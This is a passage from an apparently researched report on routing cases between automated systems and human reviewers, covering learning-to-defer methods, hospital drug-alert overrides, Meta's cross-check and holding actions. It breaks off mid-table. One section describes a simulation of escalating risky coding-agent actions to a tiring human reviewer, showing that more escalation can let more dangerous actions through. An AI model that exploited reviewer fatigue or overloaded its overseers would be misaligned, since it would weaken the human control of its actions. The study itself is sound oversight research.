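Training the model and the deferral rule together is attractive mainly because the model can leave to reviewers the cases they handle well and concentrate on the rest. For example, a reviewer might be perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, while the model can draw only one straight boundary. Trained alone on all the cases, the model compromises and may classify neither group well. Trained with the reviewer taken into account, it can ignore the reviewer's group and fit the other one. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022)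 proves that the largest possible advantage of joint training shrinks as the model becomes more flexible relative to the deferral rule. Training the model first and the deferral rule second also makes better use of scarce data, since the first stage needs no record of what reviewers decided.

Joint training also has a practical drawback. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that a jointly trained model performs worst on the cases it expects to pass on. If half the reviewers are away, the model has to decide those cases itself. For a company whose staffing varies, this seems a strong reason to train the model on all cases first.

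The surrogate's guarantee also assumes a flexible enough model. Mozannar and colleagues built an artificial example in which a perfect pair of straight boundaries existed, but every earlier method they tried, including the 2020 surrogate, failed to find a good one. They offer two remedies. The first is a new surrogate that finds a perfect pair when one exists. The second turns the original loss into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables that commercial software can solve exactly. It needs two of these variables for every training case and works only for moderately sized problems, but it lets the designer add constraints useful for escalation, such as a limit on the share of cases that go to people.

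### Several reviewers

Most organisations have more than one reviewer, and the added-class method can handle this with a separate "defer" option for each. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) give each reviewer a separate cost, which can combine a penalty for mistakes with a fixed charge for the person's time. A company could then set a higher charge for an hour of its sanctions lawyer's time than for an hour of a junior agent's. The paper proves that bringing its surrogate loss towards the minimum also lowers the real loss, although the guarantee weakens as the number of reviewers grows.

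Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the trouble comes from putting verdicts and reviewers on one list. In the simplest version, the output for each option is its chance of being right divided by 1 plus the sum of every reviewer's chance of being right. If the model's best answer has a 90% chance of being right and each reviewer has an 80% chance, the outputs with one reviewer are 0.50 for the answer and 0.44 for the reviewer. With eight reviewers, they are 0.12 for the answer and 0.11 for each reviewer. The model should still keep the case, but the difference it has to learn has shrunk to about 0.01, even if the seven extra reviewers know nothing that the first did not.

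The list also distorts training. If six of eight reviewers got a case right, the case counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. Cases that most reviewers get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on examples far from the difficult choices between keeping a case and deferring it. One proposed fix rewards only the highest-scoring reviewer among those who were right. Montreuil and colleagues show that this lowers the scores of the other correct reviewers and can hide a specialist who is the best choice for a few unusual cases.

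Their own method drops the shared list. One part of the model estimates the probability of each verdict, and a separate part for each reviewer estimates the chance that this reviewer would be right. The system then compares the numbers directly, 0.9 against 0.8 in the example, and adding a reviewer doesn't disturb the estimates for the others. In their experiments, it was the only method that both stayed stable as they added reviewers and improved on the model alone on every real data set. The tasks were standard classification benchmarks, so the results are better evidence for the diagnosis of the training problem than for gains in reviewing payments.

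### Limited hours and tired reviewers

A deferral rule that compares only accuracy would send every case to the best reviewer if that person outperformed the model and all colleagues. One remedy is a fixed penalty for each deferral, but Alves and colleagues note that a fixed penalty doesn't adjust when team members work different shifts or take days off. Their system, DeCCaF, takes each person's workload limit for the day as an input. One model estimates the chance of fraud, a second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly, and an optimiser assigns the whole batch of cases at the lowest expected cost within everyone's limits.

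Assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than assigning each in turn to the best available reviewer. Suppose there is one gift-card case and one travel case, and Ana and Ben each have time for one. Ana judges 95% of gift-card cases and 90% of travel cases correctly, while Ben judges 90% and 50% correctly. Giving Ana the gift-card case because she is better at it leaves Ben with the travel case, and together they make 1.45 correct decisions on average. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.80.

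DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a company's records usually contain. In simulated fraud-detection scenarios with teams of nine analysts, it cut the average cost of mistakes by 8.4%. The analysts were synthetic because large public data sets with several people's decisions on the same cases are very rare.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that models how a reviewer's accuracy changes within a day as they review more cases. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. On one of the paper's curves, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% after the reviewer has handled 2.5% of the session's cases, drops to 72.5% at the halfway point, and eventually approaches 50%. After the warm-up, each referral therefore lowers the reviewer's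 accuracy on later cases. FALCON learns a policy that takes this into account and keeps the share of cases referred between a lower and an upper limit.

A tired reviewer should see fewer kinds of conflict as well as fewer cases. If the reviewer's detection rate in the running example followed that curve, the break-even point would rise from about 1.05% at the peak towards 2%. Rule-only conflicts would stop being worth a review once the detection rate fell below 61%, about a dozen reviews after the halfway point. Judgment-only conflicts would remain worth reviewing throughout, since they need a detection rate of only 17%.

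Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON beat earlier methods at the same level of human involvement, even for reviewers whose fatigue patterns were not in its training. But the reviewers were simulated, and their fatigue followed the same family of curves that FALCON assumes. They also never recovered during a session, as a real person can by taking a break. The experiments show that a system can exploit a fatigue curve when one exists, but a company would have to measure its own reviewers' curve.

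### "I can't tell" as an answer

An agent can correctly conclude that a question has no definite answer without needing human help. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent can answer yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. One of the two indeterminate verdicts was correct in 150 of the audits. Whether a clinician should check an audit was a separate decision, which depended on the agent's stated confidence.

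READY, their evaluation method, chooses the confidence threshold on half of the cases and tests it on the other half. With a share *s* of cases accepted without review, of which a share *a* are right, and with reviewers who are right a share *b* of the time, the reliability of the whole system is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The difference came from how well each system's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five distinct confidence values on the cases used to set thresholds, and it could meet the target only by sending every case to review.

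Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time; no clinician reviewed any cases in the study. Under that assumption, the average share of cases sent to review, across all 16 systems and a range of targets, was 53.0%. It rose to 76.3% with reviewers who are right 80% of the time and fell to 38.9% with perfect reviewers. The study also gives a break-even point for each system, the lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still met the target. For the 76% target, this was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

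As a comparison, Chatrath and colleagues tested a policy of sending every indeterminate verdict to review. They expected it to waste effort, but it required slightly less review on average, 48.9% against 53.0%. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for yes and no verdicts, so the type of verdict helped predict errors. The researchers still object to the policy because it forces a minimum amount of review and would not adapt if indeterminate verdicts became more reliable.

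Their results suggest using both the type of verdict and the confidence. Between a right and a wrong verdict of the same type, the right one had the higher confidence 61% to 67% of the time, so confidence added some information, but not much. The kind of conflict can likewise set a starting estimate of risk, which the learned judgment's score can then raise or lower for each case.

### What the theory assumes about moral cases

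All these methods depend on knowing how often the reviewer is wrong, and on which cases. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of a hospital that installs a system for reading chest X-rays and has to learn its radiologists' strengths and weaknesses. They propose an algorithm that has the radiologist read a small number of well-chosen images. A company could test its agents on past purchases in the same way, if it later found out which ones were fraudulent.

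Moral cases often lack that later discovery. Mozannar and colleagues insist that the correct answer in the training data be separate from the reviewer's answer. For X-rays, they suggest treating the consensus of three or more radiologists as correct and comparing it with the answer of a radiologist outside that group. A company could similarly have a panel decide a sample of disputed cases. Disagreeing with the panel would then count as an error, so the system would learn to send fewer cases to a reviewer who dissents, even one who is right. The method is least trustworthy for cases like the most disputed comments in Wawer and Chudziak's study, where the human annotators were divided.

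Another view is that, in some cases, the authorised person's decision is what makes an action acceptable. The reviewer then cannot be wrong, so the learned rule always defers unless deferring carries a penalty. Mozannar and Sontag show that their framework reduces to Chow's older problem when that penalty is constant, so on this view the reject option is the right tool. The view has a serious drawback, because no measurement could then reveal a careless reviewer.

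However, many conflicts that look moral depend on facts. Questions such as whether a customer really drove across the country, or whether a payment would reach someone on a sanctions list, have correct answers. Designers can use the full theory for these questions and the simpler cost comparison for the rest.

The theory also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. That assumption fails as readily for fraud as for moral questions, because thieves change their methods and companies change their rules. The model's confidence is a poor safeguard here, since Han and colleagues found confident mistakes on unfamiliar policies.

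### Rules that nobody may waive

If a designer sets the penalty for breaking the sanctions rule at 1,000, a system that weighs penalties against benefits will break the rule whenever the benefit exceeds 1,000. A higher penalty makes exceptions rarer but doesn't rule them out, so a rule that can never be waived has to be a constraint on the possible answers. The designer minimises the system's loss subject to the condition that whenever the rule applies, the final answer is "forbid", whoever gives it.

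The simplest way to enforce this is to remove options before the system compares their scores. Take the purchase whose three outputs were 0.39 for "permit", 0.17 for "forbid" and 0.44 for "defer":

- If no rule forbids it, all three options remain and the system defers.
- If a waivable rule forbids it, the system may not choose "permit". It still defers, but if the output for "defer" had been 0.10, it would have blocked the purchase.
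- If an unwaivable rule forbids it, only "forbid" remains.

The removal has to happen each time the system runs. The exact method of Mozannar and colleagues accepts constraints during training, but a constraint that holds for every training case can still fail on a new one.

A reviewer still has to judge whether a sanctions match is genuine, and this question has its own break-even point. If paying a listed person costs 1,000 and a review costs 1, a reviewer who spots 80% of genuine matches is worth asking if the match has more than a 0.125% chance of being genuine, assuming the payment would otherwise go through. If the company instead blocks every uncertain match by default, review makes breaches more likely, because the reviewer releases one in five payments to listed people. The company has to weigh those breaches against the benefit of releasing honest customers' payments.

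## Keeping the number of alerts low enough to be read

Reviewing all 788 conflicts in the invented example at three minutes each takes 39 hours, a full working week for every 10,000 actions, and finds 26 actions that the system should stop. If a company gives its reviewers less time, they will rush reviews or skip them. The best evidence on what happens then comes from hospitals, where prescribing software has interrupted doctors with alerts based on fixed rules for more than twenty years.

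### How a drug alert works

When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software checks whether it interacts with the patient's current medicines. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied one such system in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. It had about 5,000 interaction rules, which a committee had refined over the years to reduce false alarms.

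Each rule had one of three levels. A level 1 alert warned of a life-threatening interaction, and the doctor could not continue without dropping one of the drugs. A level 2 alert warned of a likely serious injury. The doctor could cancel the order or override the alert by picking a reason, such as "will monitor as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated combination". Level 3 warnings appeared on the screen without interrupting the doctor.

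In hospitals, a soft stop is a warning that the prescriber can dismiss alone. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that a hard stop blocks the order, although some hard stops can be lifted after the prescriber takes a substantial step, such as consulting a pharmacist or specialist. In the terms used for the card company, a hospital's level 1 rules cannot be waived, and its level 2 rules can be waived by the person they interrupt. Because the prescriber also proposed the action, they are a less independent judge of it than an agent reviewing a stranger's purchase.

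### Why an override rate is not an error rate

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to research cited in the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025). In 2020, doctors at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of the 7,098 drug interaction alerts they saw (92%), according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). The most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%), a promise to adjust the dose (27%) and the patient having tolerated the combination before (26%). Doctors chose no reason in 13% of overrides.

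Even a good reviewer would have a high override rate if the rule were crude. In the running example, the rule forbids 488 actions that the learned judgment would allow, and 8 of those are bad. A perfect reviewer would therefore override the rule 480 times, a rate of 98.4%. A reviewer who approved everything unread would have a rate of 100%, so the override rate alone can barely distinguish the two.

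Someone has to judge overrides one by one to find out which were mistakes. Slight and colleagues did this for 496 overrides of level 2 alerts, taking eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. Their panel judged 68% appropriate. Among the other 158, the most common dangers were a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases), serotonin syndrome, a potentially serious drug reaction (34), and damage to the heart (26). The rate for all prescribers may differ, since the sample came only from the heaviest overriders. The panel also judged many overrides by the pair of drugs involved, which made it more likely to side with the rule even when a doctor had a good reason to make an exception.

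Nanji and colleagues did a much larger study, covering three years of alerts at one hospital with an older, home-built system. Clinicians there overrode nearly 340,000 alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on a US government patient-safety site. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, but the share depended on the kind of alert. Alanazi and colleagues quote shares of 98% for warnings about duplicate drugs and 96.5% for allergies, against 26.4% for warnings about the patient's age and 2.2% for warnings about poor kidney function. A designer needs these separate figures, not just the hospital's average, to decide which rules to drop and which to strengthen.

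Most overrides do no harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The vast majority of the overrides were appropriate, and the researchers identified 7 adverse drug events in their sample. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no harm in 43 overrides of alerts about drug pairs that doctors should never combine, though with so few cases the true rate of harm could still be about 7%. Inappropriate overrides are more dangerous. In a later intensive-care study summarised by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, they were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be linked to an actual or potential adverse drug event.

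The reasons doctors select when they override an alert are a poor guide to which overrides were careful. Slight and colleagues checked the records of 121 patients whose doctors had appropriately overridden an alert and promised to monitor them. The doctors had ordered the test in time for only 43 of these patients (35.5%). Of the 98 answers that doctors marked "other", 80 had no explanation. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), physicians at the University of Alabama at Birmingham said they often anticipate a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

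Comparing how clinicians treat serious and trivial alerts is more revealing. Clinicians at the Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts when the recorded reaction was not life-threatening and 98.5% when it was. Some of the serious alerts were surely false too, because the software often flagged a drug that was only related to the one on the patient's allergy list. Still, the gap is small enough to suggest that many clinicians had stopped reading the alerts.

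Studies also define overrides differently. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts an alert as overridden if the doctor cancels the order after seeing it but places the same order for the same patient within 48 hours. It uses this definition because many doctors who appeared to accept an alert did this. A hospital that counts only the doctor's first response will overestimate how often its alerts change a prescription.

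### What happens as alerts multiply

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for unread warnings, but the term can refer to two problems. One is *cognitive overload*, in which a clinician faces too many warnings at once to sort the useful from the useless. Sending fewer useless alerts addresses this. The other is *desensitisation*, in which a clinician responds less to a warning because they have seen it before, and the remedy is to replace old alerts or change how they look.

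Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether clinicians accept fewer alerts when they have more work or see the same alerts repeatedly. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, which held about 1.27 million clinical reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, the chance that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30%. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had per year made no difference.

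Those figures imply that sending more reminders can reduce the number that clinicians act on. If each extra reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, the number accepted per visit is proportional to *n* × 0.7ⁿ, where *n* is the number of reminders, which peaks at about 2.8 reminders. Given the statistical uncertainty in the 30%, the peak lies between two and five. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit.

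This calculation treats a comparison between clinicians as cause and effect, which the study cannot establish. Patients with complicated illnesses trigger more reminders and leave clinicians less time for them, and the study may not have fully adjusted for illness. Ancker and colleagues cite better causal evidence from a randomised trial of public health messages, in which each extra message per week cut by 41% the odds that recipients remembered the content. However, they also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden.

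The 30% also applies only to reminders. Clinicians in the study accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance of those could hardly fall further. Later papers sometimes overlook this. For example, *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* (Alshehri and Alanazi, 2023) repeats the figure for alerts in general.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders over time, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one. That was a flu vaccine reminder, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. However, after overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. Nearly a third of drug alerts were repeats, so clinicians were often alerted about decisions they had already made.

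Having few complaints doesn't prove that alerts are working. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one clinician said of ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

### The trial of a near hard stop

If prescribers click past soft stops, an obvious response is to make the important ones harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with alerts about combining the anticlotting drug warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", so the rule was about as sound as drug-interaction rules get.

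From August 2006 to February 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to one of two groups. The control group kept the hospitals' usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. For the other group, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop".

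The desired response was that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts in the near-hard-stop group (111 of 194) and 13.5% in the control group (20 of 148). The university's Institutional Review Board, which protects research participants, ended the trial after six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had waited for a drug they needed immediately, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. None came to harm.

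The trial counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder within ten minutes, so a clinician who gave up on an order the patient urgently needed would count as a success. The 57.2% therefore measures how often the block stopped orders, without showing how many of those orders were mistakes. Compared with the control rate, the near hard stop changed the outcome of about 85 of the 194 orders and caused four known delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which a trial of this size could hardly have shown.

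Even a well-founded rule has exceptions, and here some were urgent. In the card company's terms, the near hard stop was a waivable rule with a slow waiver. A delay that only inconveniences a customer buying a television can harm a patient waiting for an anticoagulant, so a binding rule needs a waiver quick enough for the most urgent legitimate case. Someone also needs to look for harm caused by blocked orders, because a hospital that tracked only the dangerous combinations it had prevented would have seen only the rule's benefits.

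Nobody appears to have foreseen the problem. The review board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. The hospitals kept pharmacists involved after the trial, and a pharmacist now calls anyone who orders both drugs to settle whether the prescription should change. About 300 patients a year still receive both, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

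### Remedies and their results

Alshehri and Alanazi describe a comparison of two hospitals. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe drug interaction warnings at the hospital whose software sorted alerts by severity, and 34% at the hospital whose software did not. This is weaker evidence for sorting if the top tier was a hard stop, like level 1 in the Harvard practices, because the software would then guarantee 100% acceptance whether or not anyone read the warning. Sorting also stops working when too many alerts are in the top tier. For *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024), Biady, Lee and colleagues showed 20 Australian doctors and pharmacists the 20 alerts that one hospital's software raised most often, all of which were labelled "major-contraindicated". One hospital doctor said "we just click past" such alerts,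 which the doctor's standard anti-nausea drugs set off almost daily.

Minor warnings can be moved into a tier that does not interrupt, but the evidence that people act on such warnings is weaker. The 2025 systematic review found only positive results for them, though none came from a randomised trial.

Ancker and colleagues report that after one hospital removed irrelevant interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists paying more attention. They had accepted 7 of every 100 alerts. If the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, and they still accepted the same 7, the override rate would be 86%. Removing the alerts still saves the pharmacists time. To show that it also made them more careful, the hospital would have to compare their responses to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

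Filters can also remove alerts that somebody needed. Alshehri and Alanazi describe a filter that suppressed 1,568 unnecessary alerts and 106 legitimate ones over three months, so about 6% of the alerts it removed were worth showing.

**Patient-specific filters.** Masud and colleagues looked for information already in patients' records that could identify false allergy alerts. Of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, 70% were for a drug the patient had received before, and 52% were for one the patient had received since the hospital recorded the allergy. They suggest that software could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of alerts. The lower figure is much safer, because a dose given before the allergy was recorded may have caused it. Even a later dose shows only that the patient was given the drug, not that they tolerated it. If the prescriber overrode the alert without reading it and nobody recorded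 how the patient fared, the filter would suppress all later alerts about that drug for that patient because of one careless override.

A machine-learning model can reduce the number of alerts by estimating which ones are worth raising. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that Sheba Medical Center in Israel compared MedAware, a commercial product that does this, with its older rule-based system. MedAware raised close to 100 times fewer alerts and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. If the eightfold rise is per alert, the total number of changes fell by about 92%, since there were only a hundredth as many alerts. If it is a total, each alert led to roughly 800 times as many changes, which would be extraordinary.

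At two medical centres in Boston, MedAware raised 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the existing system would not have raised. These correspond to conflicts where the rules permit an action and only the learned judgment flags it. Reviewers found 79.7% of a random sample clinically valid, a far higher share than is usual for rule-based alerts.

Other recent work is less mature. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) describes a system that raises an alert whenever either its rules or its learned model flags an order, which favours catching errors over limiting the number of alerts. The system missed no errors in testing, but each test covered only one to five days and contained few prescriptions that needed correcting. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes a prototype that reads patients' free-text allergy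 histories and outperformed ordinary rules on synthetic patients. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, reports success with tiered alerts, compulsory justifications and learned suppression only in single-site studies.

Some of these models learn from how each prescriber has responded to past alerts, which is risky. Roughly a third of the overrides that Slight and colleagues examined were inappropriate. A model trained to treat every override as proof that the alert was useless would also hide warnings that prescribers were wrong to dismiss, and the hospital would lose its record of those dismissals. The training labels should come from expert reviews of the overrides or from patient outcomes.

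### A simulation in which more review does harm

Coding agents, which run commands on a computer for a user, often ask for permission much as prescribing software does. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used 125 possible actions by such agents to study how many a system should send to a person. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system escalated everything above a threshold.

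With a reviewer who never tires, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything, because Turan counted a catastrophic miss as 50 times as costly as a false alarm. He then made the reviewer tire. The simulated reviewer is always right for the first *C* reviews, after which reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond *C*)).

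| Reviews before fatigue begins (*C*) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The peak arises because each extra review lowers the quality of those after it. Suppose 30 reviews remain, all on the falling part of the curve, where each extra review lowers the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points. If two-thirds of the 30 concern dangerous actions, adding one more case ahead of them means the reviewer catches, on average, 0.02 × 30 × ⅔ = 0.4 fewer of those actions. The extra case is worth escalating only if the reviewer has a better than 40% chance of finding something dangerous in it.

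Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the fatigue formula, which he assumed without fitting it to real reviewers. The 64% and 72% therefore don't show how much a company should escalate. Two-thirds of the actions in his study were also dangerous, compared with 1% in the running example, and his reviewer starts out perfect and never takes a break. If reviewers tired more slowly, the peak would move upwards, and with no fatigue it would disappear.

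The reminder figures in the hospital records also imply a peak, but they suggest a different cause. Turan's reviewer tires as reviews accumulate. Ancker and colleagues found a strong effect of crowded visits and repeated reminders, but no effect of yearly workload. This does not refute Turan, because yearly totals are a crude measure of one person's workload in an afternoon. But if pointless cases do more harm than a high number of cases does, a company gains more by removing the pointless ones than by capping the total.

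### Trimming the 39 hours

In the running example, the 300 conflicts where only the learned judgment forbids the action take 15 hours to review and contain 18 bad actions, or 50 minutes of review per bad action. The 488 conflicts where only the rule forbids the action take over 24 hours and contain 8, or about three hours per bad action.

Suppose the company copies the allergy filter and exempts customers who have made the same long drive before without disputing a payment. If that removes half of the 480 harmless rule-only conflicts and none of the bad ones, total workload drops from 39 hours to 27. Bad actions then make up 3.2% of the remaining rule-only conflicts, double the previous share.

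A real filter would probably drop some bad actions too. With the earlier figures, in which a missed bad action costs as much as 100 reviews and the reviewer catches 80%, the company roughly breaks even if the filter drops three of the eight. It would save 243 reviews and let through an average of 2.4 bad actions that the reviewer would have caught. That comparison assumes the lighter load doesn't make the reviewer more accurate. If it raised the detection rate from 80% to 90%, the reviewer would stop an average of 20.7 of the remaining 23 bad actions, almost as many as the 20.8 of 26 stopped without the filter.

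## Routing the case, and what the system does while it waits

Even with fewer conflicts to review, a system's designers must still decide who reviews each one and what happens to the action until that person answers. Social media companies have long had to make both decisions in bulk. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best documented example. In 2022, the Oversight Board, an independent body that issues binding rulings on Meta's moderation of posts, examined one of Meta's review systems in detail.

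### From classifier to policy staff

A disputed post on Facebook or Instagram can pass through several levels:

- Software checks new posts against the company's rules, the Community Standards. It deals with clear cases itself and sends others to a person.
- General reviewers, some of them outsourced, apply the rules as written.
- Regional teams, who know a country's language and circumstances, take a second look at selected posts.
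- A specialist group called the Early Response Team decides posts that the regional team still considers violations.
- Policy, legal and communications staff join the hardest cases, and a few go to the company's leadership.

According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, from December 2022, only the Early Response Team and the levels above it could depart from the letter of a rule. They could leave up a post that broke a rule if the public had an interest in seeing it, or if it broke the rule's wording but not its purpose. Only they could enforce some other rules, such as part of the ban on violent threats against law enforcement officials, because those rules depend on context.

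Meta says in its published reply to the Board that quality and consistency suffer when larger groups of reviewers make such decisions. The restriction also makes the lower levels easier to supervise, because a manager can check a general reviewer's decision against the text of the rule but has no text to check an exception against. In the card company's terms, the general reviewer decides whether a rule applies, and the specialist decides whether to waive it.

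Very few posts reach reviewers who can grant exceptions. In 2022, cross-check sent them about 0.01% of the content that Meta had identified as breaking a policy. The Board therefore called it misleading for Meta to claim that the same policies apply to all users. The Early Response Team had the authority to decide but no language or regional expertise, so it relied on the regional team for translations and background. Meta has since promised to use reviewers who speak the language wherever possible.

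The card company could divide its work similarly. Any trained agent can take the 300 judgment-only conflicts. The 488 rule-only conflicts need someone with authority to waive the rule, although a junior agent can first check whether the rule applies.

### Cross-check and its backlog

Cross-check is Meta's system for catching wrongful removals before they happen. When the Oversight Board studied it, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day.

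Posts enter cross-check in two ways. The list-based route covers every flagged post from certain politicians, news organisations, advertisers and others. In October 2021 the lists held about 660,000 users and other entities, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The ranked route, which Meta introduced in 2021, can include anyone's posts. Software scores each flagged post on factors such as how sensitive the topic is, how many people are likely to see the post and how likely the flag is to be a mistake, then queues the highest-scoring posts for review.

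Meta removed a listed user's post only if every reviewer in the chain judged it a violation, and the process ended as soon as one reviewer cleared it. If each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of violating posts, independently of the others, a violating post stays up 19% of the time after two reviews (1 − 0.9²) and 34% of the time after four. If each reviewer also wrongly judges 10% of harmless posts to be violations, two reviews remove only 1% of harmless posts. This process therefore protects harmless posts well but leaves many violations up. Meta told the Board that it generally preferred this tradeoff for cross-checked posts, "due to the perception of censorship".

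Listed users' posts also stayed fully visible while they awaited review. Meta's goal for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation, but a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post spent 222 days in the queue. Meta acknowledged that a post gets most of its views soon after it goes up, so a removal after five days prevents little of the harm. The Board cites press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that the video drew 56 million views before Meta removed it more than a day later. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog.

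If no reviewer reached a post on the ranked route within two to four days, Meta applied its first decision, usually to remove the post or put a warning screen over it. But when reviewers reached ranked posts, they reversed the first decision about 80% of the time in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. If the unreviewed posts resembled the reviewed ones, most of those decisions were mistakes. The true share may be lower, because the software moves the most likely mistakes to the front of the queue.

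Like a hospital's override rate, the reversal rate does not show which decision was right. For listed users it ranged from 30% to 90% over a year. The Board criticised Meta for providing no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

### What Meta has changed

Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program* reported that Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part. Meta promised deadlines for reviews and an end to the list-based backlog, and said it would explore a time limit for listed users' posts during surges. It said it already removed some extremely severe posts while they awaited review. It refused to disclose who is on the lists, arguing that this would make those accounts targets, and refused to publish how many views violating posts get while they await review.

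The Oversight Board has since reported that Meta cleared its outstanding backlogs for listed users and cut a list of enforcement exemptions by more than half, but this does not show how long a new case waits. The closest later figures on speed are for a related channel, through which civil-society groups called Trusted Partners report posts to Meta. According to Meta's *Measuring performance*, the company resolved 69% of these reports within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% two years later.

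The appeals queue is much bigger. Users submitted more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024, according to Meta's *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board*. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 365,000 hours, a month's work for about 2,300 people. In 2025, after consulting the Board on how to extend cross-check to more users, Meta put more resources into a system that sends a case to further reviewers until a majority agree.

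A larger change that year affected which posts Meta flags. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026) describes how, from January 2025, the company focused its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations. For lesser violations it now waits for a user's report before acting, and it generally requires much more confidence before removing a post. This should reduce wrongful removals, and therefore the need for second reviews, but it also leaves more minor violations up until someone reports them.

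### Choosing a holding action

A holding action is what the system does until the reviewer answers. There are four main options.

| Holding action | Example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse for now | Decline the purchase and ask the customer to call | The harm would be immediate and hard to undo, and waiting costs little |
| Proceed and review afterwards | Approve a small purchase and check it that evening | The harm is small or easy to reverse |
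| Take a reversible partial step | Accept an order for a television but delay the shipment | The system can block most of the harm and keep most of the benefit |
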